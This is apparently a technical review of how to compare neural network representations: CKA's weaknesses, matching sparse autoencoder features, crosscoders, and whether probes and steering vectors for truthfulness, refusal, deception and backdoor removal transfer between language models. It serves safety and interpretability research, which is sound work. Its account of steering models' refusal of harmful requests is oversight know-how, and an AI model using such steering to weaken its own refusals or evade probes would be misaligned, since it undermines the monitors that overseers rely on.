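CKA ranked first for language, but it can still do badly on individual tests. One ReSi test checks whether a measure can group models by how much they rely on a shortcut, an artificial feature that reveals the correct label during training. For BERT on movie reviews, CKA scored 0.38 out of 1, while three neighbor-based measures scored 0.64. CKA scored 1 on the same test with an image classifier. Preprocessing also affected the scores. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they rescale the representations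 to equal size scored 0.49 and 0.86 at grouping BERT models by how many of their training labels were random.

The language models in ReSi were BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned as classifiers, and the benchmark normally uses only the last layer. Kornblith and colleagues found ten shared dimensions for ten classes, so the largest directions in that layer probably separate the classes. If so, CKA's weighting by variance favors the information that determines the output. In the middle layers of a general-purpose language model, the largest direction may instead reflect the first token or the length of the text, so CKA's ranking in ReSi may not hold there.

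Islam and colleagues reran the tests with their own measure, which uses only each input's nearest neighbors and fixes their total weight per input. This limits the influence of outliers. The measure outperformed the others on vision models, but CKA still did best on language models.

### Changing CKA without changing behavior

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens when some inputs move away from the others. Take a centered representation, copy it, and shift a share ρ of the inputs in the copy by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

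(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / average squared length of the inputs) · √γ,

where m is the mean position of the shifted inputs before the move and γ is the participation ratio of the original. If one typical input out of 10,000 moves and γ is 50, the limit is 0.0001 × 1 × 7.1, or about 0.0007. The other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another. The next layer can ignore the shift entirely if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.

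They confirmed the effect on an image classifier with 10,000 training images. They moved one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes, so the same linear classifier labeled over 90% of the images correctly before and after the move, but CKA fell to nearly zero. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, although the image had to move very far.

Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce whatever CKA scores they chose between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% when all the layers were made to look alike, and 85.4% when they were all made to look different. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot. In the network whose layers all looked alike, part of one class had moved far away from the other images, much as in the theorem, though the training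 procedure did not explicitly require this.

Models are not ordinarily trained with such a goal, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. They advise the most caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded ones. But language models can come close to the theorem's conditions without manipulation, because massive activations put a few tokens far from all the others.

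In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it gives that unit nearly all the variance in its layer. If the layer has 1,000 independent units that started with equal variance, its CKA with the original layer falls to about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. So even when two networks have a low CKA, a probe trained on one may still work on the other after a simple conversion.

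### Similar outputs from different representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two language models' final representations must match if the models give exactly the same probabilities to every next token, but need not match if the probabilities are only nearly the same. Comparing the models' outputs is therefore not a safe substitute for comparing their activations.

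Most language models and image classifiers score each possible output by taking the inner product of the input's final-layer vector and the output's unembedding vector, then convert the scores to probabilities. If two such models assign identical probabilities to the outputs, and their vectors vary in enough directions, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

The guarantee fails when the probabilities are close but not equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that each group inputs into one cluster per label, with the clusters arranged around a circle. In the second model, the same clusters are in a different order, and the unembedding vectors move with them. Lengthening all the unembedding vectors pushes the probability of the top label toward 1 in both models. The second most likely label still differs between the models, but it has almost no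 probability in either.

One study measured the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each outcome by its probability. As the unembedding vectors grew from length 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. KL divergence can thus miss large differences in unlikely outputs, much as CKA can miss small directions.

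Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way, with two-dimensional final layers, showed a similar rearrangement. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their CCA correlation was 0.55. They therefore show that networks can perform equally well with different representations, but they are not a natural example of the theorem because their outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1).

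Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between output distributions that does guarantee similar representations when it is small. It compares log probabilities, so unlikely outputs count too. If the distance is at most ε and the final layer has M dimensions, their measure of dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.0001. Even the two-dimensional image classifiers had outputs too far apart for the bound to be useful. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations. The theory covers only the final layer, but researchers often place probes and steering vectors in the middle of a network.

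Networks can also match on every standard similarity score and still organize their units differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training goal pushed each unit to specialize in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They compared how the units were organized by treating each unit as a point, positioned by its responses to the images, and measuring how well the shapes of the two clouds of points matched.

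| Comparison with ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Specialized networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the organization of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The specialized networks relied on more separate sets of units for each digit, and they were somewhat less accurate on heavily blurred images (28% against 32%). In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that as few as 5% of the neurons could nearly reproduce the full population's similarity scores. That is plausible if the largest directions are spread over many neurons, because a small sample would then recover them.

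These results are consistent with the theorem by Yamins and Nayebi that linear agreement at two adjacent layers forces the individual units to match. The theorem requires a task that uses every unit, and recognizing digits is easy enough to leave some unused. How much the organization of units matters depends on the claim. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ignore rotations by design, and a cross-model map can undo a rotation before anyone applies a probe or steering vector. But a claim that two networks use the same circuits requires evidence about the units and their connections, which none of these scores provide.

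## Matching sparse autoencoder features across models

CKA and RSA compare whole layers, but many safety claims concern individual features, such as a direction for refusal or deception. Researchers often extract these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. For an activation vector x, it computes

h = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dh + c.

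The entries of h are the features' activations on the current token. Each column of D is a feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while holding nearly all entries of h at zero, either by penalizing the total activation (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the k most active features (TopK). The full set of features, called a dictionary, is usually much larger than the layer. For example, a dictionary for a 512-unit layer of Pythia-70m may have 32,768 features.

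To compare two dictionaries, a researcher first has to decide which features to pair. In CKA, matching rows belong to the same input, but features have no such correspondence. Feature 17, for example, may respond to months in one dictionary and to semicolons in the other. The way features are paired can itself add similarity to the result.

### Pairing features by shared tokens

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries from several pairs of language models as follows:

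1. Run the same text through both models and record every feature's activation on every token. The models must share a tokenizer.
2. Pair each feature of model A with the feature of model B whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.
3. Drop pairs whose top five tokens include punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding.
4. Keep a pair only if its two features have at least one top-five token in common. If several features of A have the same partner in B, drop them too.
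5. Put the decoder vectors in two tables, with one pair per row, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
6. Re-pair the rows at random and compute the scores again.

Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. This comparison used only ten random pairings, so the permutation p-value could not be lower than 1/11, but the gap is far too large to be chance. In the smaller models, nearly all layer pairs after the first layer had p-values of 0.01 or less.

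These scores describe only part of each dictionary. The filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs, with a range of 10–30%, but only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. They also raised the scores. For one pair of Pythia layers, dropping features that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. For two dictionaries trained on one tiny model, dropping features for periods and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while dropping features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it unchanged. Lan and colleagues suggest that punctuation features make bad pairs because a feature active on "!" may respond to a name just before it, while its partner responds to food. If so, two features could also be active on the same ordinary word for different reasons.

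They also compared groups of features whose top tokens belong to one concept, using lists of keywords:

| Concept | Pythia: pairs | SVCCA (shuffled) | RSA | Gemma: pairs | SVCCA (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
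| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

The Pythia columns compare layer 3 of the 70m model with layer 5 of the 160m model, and the Gemma columns compare layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. Every SVCCA score in the table was significant except Countries in Gemma (p = 0.07). That score is based on only 21 pairs, so it is weak evidence that the models represent countries differently.

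The shuffled scores suggest that SVCCA captured very little of the geometry here. Two unrelated lists of n numbers have an average absolute correlation of about 0.8/√n, which is 0.05 for 228 pairs, 0.12 for 46 and 0.16 for 24. The shuffled scores are close to these values, as they would be if each score came from a single direction per model. Averaging over two directions would have raised them by about half. If each score did come from a single direction, the 0.70 for Gemma-2 means only that the paired features' positions along that direction correlate at 0.70. RSA uses all the distances between features, so its 0.195 better indicates how much of the layout the models share.

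### What random re-pairing excludes

Lan and colleagues compared each concept's score with scores obtained after shuffling the pairs within the concept, and with scores for randomly chosen sets of features of the same size. Passing both tests shows that the pairing matters and that the score is higher than two arbitrary sets of features would get. It doesn't show that the models share anything beyond words, because the researchers selected the pairs by shared tokens.

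Two static embeddings trained on different text would pass the same tests if someone paired their vectors by word, because both reflect similar co-occurrence statistics. Among the Pythia concept groups, month names had the highest RSA score by far, at 0.76. Karkada and colleagues showed that co-occurrence alone arranges the months in a circle.

The keyword groups also rely on literal word matches. Of the 24 Emotions features in Pythia-70m, four had "free" among their top tokens and four had "pain". "Free" is on the keyword list, but it often has nothing to do with emotion. Lan and colleagues ruled out one kind of distortion by checking that no single keyword dominated the group, but this doesn't show that the features detect anything beyond individual words.

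A stricter null model would use the within-group shuffle described earlier, re-pairing features only within the same word or topic. If the groups are words, a feature for "free" in the sense of "at no cost" could swap partners with one for "free" in the sense of "at liberty", but not with one for "pain". Any similarity above that baseline would come from agreement at a finer level than the word or topic, such as agreement about word senses.

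The Emotions group is just large enough for this. Most of its words have two to four features, which allows tens of thousands of re-pairings, but about six features are the only ones for their word, so they can't be re-paired. For such features, a researcher could replace each decoder vector with a static embedding of its top token and compute a partial correlation, as in the section on co-occurrence.

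Lan and colleagues propose a stricter test that would compare a concept group with equally large sets of highly correlated feature pairs from the whole dictionary. This would show whether features for one concept match better than other well-matched features. It would not remove the lexical agreement, because the comparison pairs also share tokens.

Closely matched control features can be hard to find. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tried to match each feature that responds to a single token with other features whose decoder vectors were equally similar to that token's embedding, within 0.02. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, the median single-token feature had zero to two such matches, depending on the layer. In the four Llama-3.1-8B layers studied, the median was zero. At layer 1 of that model, single-token features had a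 median cosine of 0.65 with their token's embedding, so their decoder vectors are largely copies of token embeddings.

### A randomized model as a baseline

In an appendix, Lan and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of Pythia-70m whose weights were random except for the trained token embeddings, and compared the features with those of the original model. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and the filters kept only about 1% of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects structure the model computes, not just patterns in the text.

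The result counts against the simplest lexical explanation, that both dictionaries mainly copied the token embeddings. The random model had the same embeddings, and the residual stream carries them through every layer, so copying should have produced higher scores. But a random model has not learned which words occur in similar contexts beyond what its embeddings contain, so the test can't exclude co-occurrence as the source of similarity between two trained models.

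The autoencoders in this test were also weak. Lan and colleagues trained them on 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia autoencoders used in the main comparison were trained on about 8 billion. With these weaker autoencoders, the filters kept only 2–4% of pairs even when both models were trained. Two of them, trained on the same Pythia-70m with different random seeds, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at matching layers. The autoencoders therefore probably account for some of the low similarity to the random model. A better baseline for comparing two trained models would be two random models, with equally good autoencoders in both comparisons.

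### Features that do not recur in the same model

If two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds disagree, a disagreement between dictionaries for different models may not reflect any difference between the models.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how many features two autoencoders share when they are trained on the same activations in the same order and differ only in their random starting weights. They matched features once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of 32,768 features were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B. With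 nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

These rates are far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 131,072 others in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07. At least some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and an automated test gave that description a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with responded to fragments of longer words, and the cosine between the two was 0.10.

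How often features match across seeds depends heavily on the dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), features in a 15-feature dictionary matched 93.3% of the time. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, L1 penalties and longer training. Google DeepMind also told them that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may have inflated an earlier study's matches between neighboring layers. Lan and colleagues used that collection for Gemma-2-2B and 9B, but the shared seed may have had little effect on their results, because the two models have different widths and their autoencoders can't have had identical starting weights.

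Match rates for autoencoder features can be compared with those for a simpler decomposition, such as principal component analysis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained autoencoders for text-embedding models on different datasets. Under a strict matching rule, 25–57% of the autoencoder features matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components. The autoencoder features were therefore more reproducible, but often half or more of them had no match.

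One-to-one matching can also miss agreement. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for days of the week and the other has separate features for weekdays and weekends. If each day is equally common and produces equally strong activations, the general feature has an activation similarity of √(5/7) ≈ 0.85 with the weekday feature and √(2/7) ≈ 0.53 with the weekend feature. The matching keeps the first pair and leaves the weekend feature without a good match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses optimal transport, which would divide the general feature between the two, with 5/7 going to weekdays and 2/7 to weekends.

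They also prove that two features can have identical decoder vectors but never be active together, as the weekday and weekend features could, or have perpendicular decoder vectors but be active on exactly the same tokens. Lan and colleagues pair features by activation, while Paulo and Belrose pair them by weights, so their match rates measure different kinds of similarity.

The unstable features may still occupy a stable region of activation space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 seeds and found that the main directions spanned by one seed's unstable features also fit other seeds' unstable features well. Different runs seem to divide up the same space in different ways. The instability is therefore less of a concern for comparing layers than for monitoring a single feature.

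*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in some models, the most important features recur less often across runs than features in general. It ranked features by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models with a dominant principal direction, only 5–11% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. Each run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features, and those features filled the top of the ranking. Removing that direction before training raised the top-50 rate to 73–99.5% in the affected models, but the rate for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

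According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially. A feature for deception could easily be rare or context-specific.

### The rotation experiment

Another way to compare features is to apply one model's autoencoder directly to another model's activations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this with a tiny model that checks sequences of brackets and with nine training runs of Pythia-70m. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for a reconstruction worse than the mean.

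In the tiny model, the autoencoder's explained variance on a sibling model's activations was negative at every internal layer. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's forum post about the experiment, notes that the autoencoder did better on random Gaussian vectors with a realistic mean and covariance, scoring 0.94 to 0.98. After McCann fitted a single rotation to align the two models' activations, the sibling's score rose to between 0.976 and 0.990. In Pythia-70m, the layer averages ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 before rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 after it.

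The initial failure is expected because the two runs use different coordinates and an encoder detects features along fixed directions. McCann concludes from the recovery that features are universal up to a rotation. But the noise, which has no structure beyond its mean and covariance, scored nearly as high as the rotated sibling. A rotation that aligns the largest directions could therefore produce most of the recovery, even if the models shared few individual features.

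McCann's test of individual features is more informative. McCann applied one model's autoencoder to both models and correlated each feature's activations between them across the same tokens. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation by layer rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, and between 15% and 51% of features exceeded 0.5. Noise would give correlations near zero, so the models do share some feature-level structure. They share much less than the explained variance suggests, and some of the correlation may again come from both models processing the same words.

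Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation. Before any rotation, about 99% of features in the middle layers of Pythia-70m had a match in the other model's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.91 to 0.93. If a random rotation separates the models, the best match among 4,096 features in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and moved little from them, since McCann used only about 65,000 tokens to train and evaluate them. Decoder vectors could then match even between unrelated models. Comparing each trained decoder vector with its own starting value would show whether this happened.

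### Looking for features that only one model has

Someone auditing a new model often cares most about what is new in it. Suppose the new model has three features for concealing its intentions and the old model has none. Lan and colleagues' procedure pairs each of the three with the closest available feature in the old model, and the filters then probably drop the pair, because the two features share no top token. The similarity score is then the same whether or not the new features exist.

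A crosscoder avoids separate pairing by learning one dictionary for both models. It encodes the two models' activations on the same text into a single list of features, and gives each feature one decoder vector per model. If feature i has decoder vectors a_i in model A and b_i in model B, its relative norm is

‖a_i‖ / (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖).

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a value near 1 or 0 indicates one that belongs to a single model.

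The usual training objective favors shared features. A concept that both models represent can reduce both reconstruction errors, while a concept found in one model can reduce only one. If each reduction is the same size, the shared concept lowers the total error twice as much, so a dictionary with limited room will learn it first. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after comparing two differently designed language models. Its crosscoder placed 18,940 features in the shared range, but some of these had nearly opposite decoder vectors in the two models.

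 That is weak evidence on its own, since decoder vectors from two models are hard to compare if the models use different coordinates.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces a dedicated feature crosscoder to counter this preference. It divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Only A's features and the shared ones can help reconstruct A, and likewise for B. A feature therefore no longer has to be useful to both models to get a place in the dictionary.

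Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. Every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the new design. The new design also found more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all the concepts, but it produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, because researchers can check false positives but not features the crosscoder missed.

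In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the new crosscoder found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Adding the Qwen feature's direction made Qwen's answers about Tiananmen Square more like propaganda, and subtracting it made them more truthful. A standard crosscoder trained on the same two models found only one version of the Communist Party feature, which was broader and less exclusive to Qwen. A second comparison found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

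To check exclusivity without the crosscoder, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to carry over each feature's direction. They then steered both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. More of the new crosscoder's exclusive features got the maximum exclusivity score, meaning the effect did not carry over. However, a map fitted to minimize squared error fits large directions best, so a small feature could fail to carry over because the map is poor, even if the other model has an equivalent.

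The features found also depend on the random seed. All three runs found the broad Communist Party feature, but only two found American exceptionalism. Most of the features labeled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. They also stress that "exclusive" describes a model's representations, so Llama may be able to describe the Communist Party's positions accurately without having a matching direction for them.

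Crosscoders can also err in the other direction, by making shared features look specific to one model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids the L1 penalty because it can cause this error. The dedicated design has a similar weakness, since it reserves thousands of places for exclusive features whether or not the models differ. A useful null comparison would be to train the same crosscoder on two training runs of one model. The number of features that still received the maximum exclusivity score would indicate how many to expect from a change of seed alone.

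## Whether safety-related directions and probes transfer between models

The claim that an old model's probes and steering vectors will work on a new model can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

People who say that safety-related directions or probes transfer between two models may mean that the models' activation spaces are similar overall. A debiased CKA or neighbor overlap well above a suitable null model is evidence of this, but it reveals little about any particular probe because low-variance directions barely affect CKA.

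Researchers who say that a safety-related direction transfers from an old model to a new one may mean that it has a counterpart in the new model. To show this, they have to carry the direction over without using labeled examples from the new model, then check that it separates, for instance, honest from deceptive statements there.

Researchers who say a direction transfers may instead mean that its counterpart in the new model has the same effect on what that model writes. Accurate detection can't establish this, since a model may represent a property that has no effect on its output. Researchers have to shift the new model's activations along the counterpart and check that behavior changes about as much as it does with the new model's own steering vector.

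The first claim can be true when the second is false. In the example with cat, dog, car and truck, the two networks had a CKA of 0.94, but the size direction in network A had no counterpart in network B.

### Fitting a cross-model map

Because the units of two models don't match up, a researcher needs a map to carry a direction from one to the other. The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Run the same neutral texts, such as encyclopedia sentences, through models A and B, and record one layer of each.
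2. Fit a linear map from A to B, h_B ≈ M·h_A + b, where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. Fit a second map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c.
3. Use labeled examples to find a steering vector v, or a probe with weights w, in model A.
4. Carry it over. The steering vector becomes Mv, and the probe's weights become Nᵀw.
5. Test a probe on labeled examples in B, or a steering vector on B's behavior. Compare the result with B's own probe or steering vector.

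Steering vectors and probes transfer between models differently because a steering vector is a change in activations, while a probe scores activations. M converts a change in A's activations into the matching change in B's, and the constant b cancels. To use A's probe on B, one converts B's activations into A's with N and then scores them, which amounts to scoring B's activations directly with the weights Nᵀw.

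Suppose model B's two units have the same activations as model A's, except that B's first unit is ten times as large. A probe that adds A's two units has weights (1, 1). Getting the same score in B requires weights (0.1, 1), but the steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B. Using (10, 1) as a probe would give the first unit 100 times too much weight. If the map from A to B is a pure rotation, the rules for converting probes and steering vectors give the same vector.

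If researchers fit the map on harmful and harmless requests, the regression can learn to connect A's harm direction with B's from those examples, even if the models have little else in common. Using the map is then much like using labeled examples from B. A map fitted on neutral text can transfer the harm direction only if ordinary variation in the two models already connects A's direction with B's.

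A drawback of neutral text is that rare properties hardly vary in it. Ridge regression, a common way to fit the map, penalizes large entries in M, which shrinks directions with low variance the most. A penalty that preserves 99% of a direction with variance 100 preserves only 50% of a direction with variance 1. A failed transfer may therefore be due to a poor map, as with features that seem exclusive to one model.

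### Probes carry over better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran this experiment on instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia and used them to transfer directions for truthful answers and positive reviews. Six ordered pairs of models and two properties gave twelve transfers.

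The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, where chance is 0.5. Each model's own probe reached 0.96 to 0.98. Probes transferred from another model kept 81–91% of that advantage over chance, for an AUROC of roughly 0.87 to 0.94.

The transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the matching probe in 11 of the 12 transfers. To compare the vectors fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each one until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a vector could seem better just because it disturbed the model more.

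The gap between probes and steering vectors is less certain than it looks. AUROC can't exceed 1, so it compresses differences between good probes. On a scale without that limit, the transferred probes kept 65–79% of the separation between the classes and beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 transfers. Nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also explained 48–70% of the variance in neutral text but only 13–47% in the truthfulness and sentiment texts, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps.

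Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a property may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one unit outputs the property plus noise, and another outputs the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, leaving just the property. But the property changes only the first unit, so a steering vector should push only that unit. Sadeghi and Becker found that, for truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the difference between the average true and average false answer.

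Transfer can also depend heavily on the particular direction. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a small Gemma 2 model's responses and transferred them to a larger Gemma 2 model. The results fell into two clusters, with the vectors for some languages transferring almost completely and those for others hardly at all.

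### Backdoors, refusal and ten behaviors

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) tests the transfer of steering vectors on two safety tasks. These are removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and controlling whether a model refuses harmful requests. The researchers learned maps between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and reported that the transferred vectors changed outputs in predictable ways. They also used smaller models to steer larger ones.

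These results concern behavior, so they support the claim that the counterpart has the same effect. They are weaker evidence that the models were already organized alike. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) notes that a concurrent study, apparently this one, fitted its maps on the same data it used for its steering vectors. That study also relied mainly on nonlinear maps and got mixed or negative results with linear ones.

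Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tested ten properties in five families of instruction-tuned models: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. They gave every model the same 300 reference prompts, called anchors, and described each activation by its cosine similarities to that model's 300 anchor activations. This put all the models' activations in the same format, so they could train a classifier on four models and test it on the fifth.

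When the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, the classifier picked the right property out of ten with an average accuracy of 0.83. Separate classifiers for each property separated positive from negative examples with a mean AUROC of 0.95. For Gemma, the accuracy was 0.16 (chance is 0.10) and the mean AUROC was 0.74. The average cosine similarity between matching directions was 0.79 among the other four models and 0.19 between them and Gemma. For factual questions and scientific reasoning, the similarity with Gemma was slightly negative.

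Gemma might have counterparts that Kim and Han's method misses. Sadeghi and Becker used a fitted map to transfer probes to and from a newer Gemma model, with little loss in performance. Kim and Han's method relies on cosine similarity, and Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few units with very large activations can dominate that measure. Gemma activations can be very large, which may be why the method misses counterparts. Standardizing the units before computing the cosines would test this explanation.

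A simpler possible explanation for the high scores in the other four families is that the classifiers recognize datasets. The positive examples for each of the ten properties come from a single dataset, such as GSM8K for math and CivilComments for toxicity, and only gender bias and race bias share one. A classifier that recognized the dataset perfectly and guessed between those two properties would have an accuracy of 0.90. The actual classifiers could hardly tell the two apart, and their accuracy on them averaged 0.49 to 0.64, depending on the model.

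Four of the ten tests of individual properties have a related problem, because their positive and negative examples come from different datasets. The toxicity test, for example, compares toxic online comments with news articles, so a classifier could get a perfect score by telling comments from news. The mean AUROC in the group of four families was about 0.99 for these four properties and 0.92 for the other six.

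The anchors are also not neutral, since 120 of the 300 prompts come from collections about toxicity or safety, and several collections supply both anchors and test examples. Kim and Han checked that no individual prompt appears in both, but a math problem could still stand out because it resembles the anchors from GSM8K. They also chose each model's layer by how well its directions matched those of the other families, which requires labeled examples from the supposedly unseen model. Selecting layers this way made little difference, because using the layer five-eighths of the way up every model gave about the same AUROC.

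The refusal classifier passed a better test, XSTest, in which safe requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" use the same alarming words as unsafe ones such as "How can I kill a person?". Without retraining, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 in the group of four families and 0.78 on Gemma. A classifier that relied on vocabulary alone would be unlikely to reach 0.96. On another benchmark, JailbreakBench, the average AUROC for the four families was 0.81.

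Kim and Han also steered Mistral with directions averaged over the other four families. The table gives the change in each behavior between the strongest push against the direction and the strongest push along it:

| Behavior and test set | Carried direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
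| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger over joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The transferred directions clearly had more effect than the random one, though one random direction isn't enough to estimate how much such effects vary. Refusal transferred better than sentiment or emotion, whose transferred directions had less than half the effect of Mistral's own. However, the refusal score is the share of responses that a safety classifier judged safe, so an irrelevant or garbled answer could count as a refusal. Steering along the bias directions had no consistent effect, even with Mistral's own.

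### From language models to image generators

An image generator typically includes a text encoder, which turns the user's prompt into activations that guide the image. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transferred a safety direction from a language model to the text encoders of four generators. They computed the direction from 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene with and without unsafe content. They fitted the maps between the models on 27,000 harmless captions and Wikipedia texts, so they needed no unsafe examples from the target encoders.

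They then measured the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe on 4,703 prompts. The carried direction in this table comes from Llama-3.1-8B through a ridge regression map:

| Steering | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 29% | 38% | 30% |
| Carried direction | 11% | 12% | 17% | 11% |
| Target's own direction | 9% | 10% | 16% | 9% |
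| Random direction | 28% | 30% | 22% | 17% |
| Names of unsafe categories | 15% | 18% | 41% | 28% |

The carried direction did nearly as well as the target's own direction in all four generators. But in each generator, one of the controls achieved more than half the reduction of the target's own direction. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, that control was a random direction, so much of the benefit there may come from disturbing the encoder. The random direction also damaged image quality more than the carried one.

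On the two Flux models, the control that worked was a vector made from the names of the unsafe categories. The direction from the prompt pairs may also depend heavily on particular words. One pair contrasts a man lying still on a sidewalk with a bloodied corpse lying there. Averaging many such differences gives a direction away from words like "bloodied" and "corpse", and pushing a text encoder away from those words should make the generated images safer. This is useful in practice, but the two models could share such a direction without sharing any broader concept of safety.

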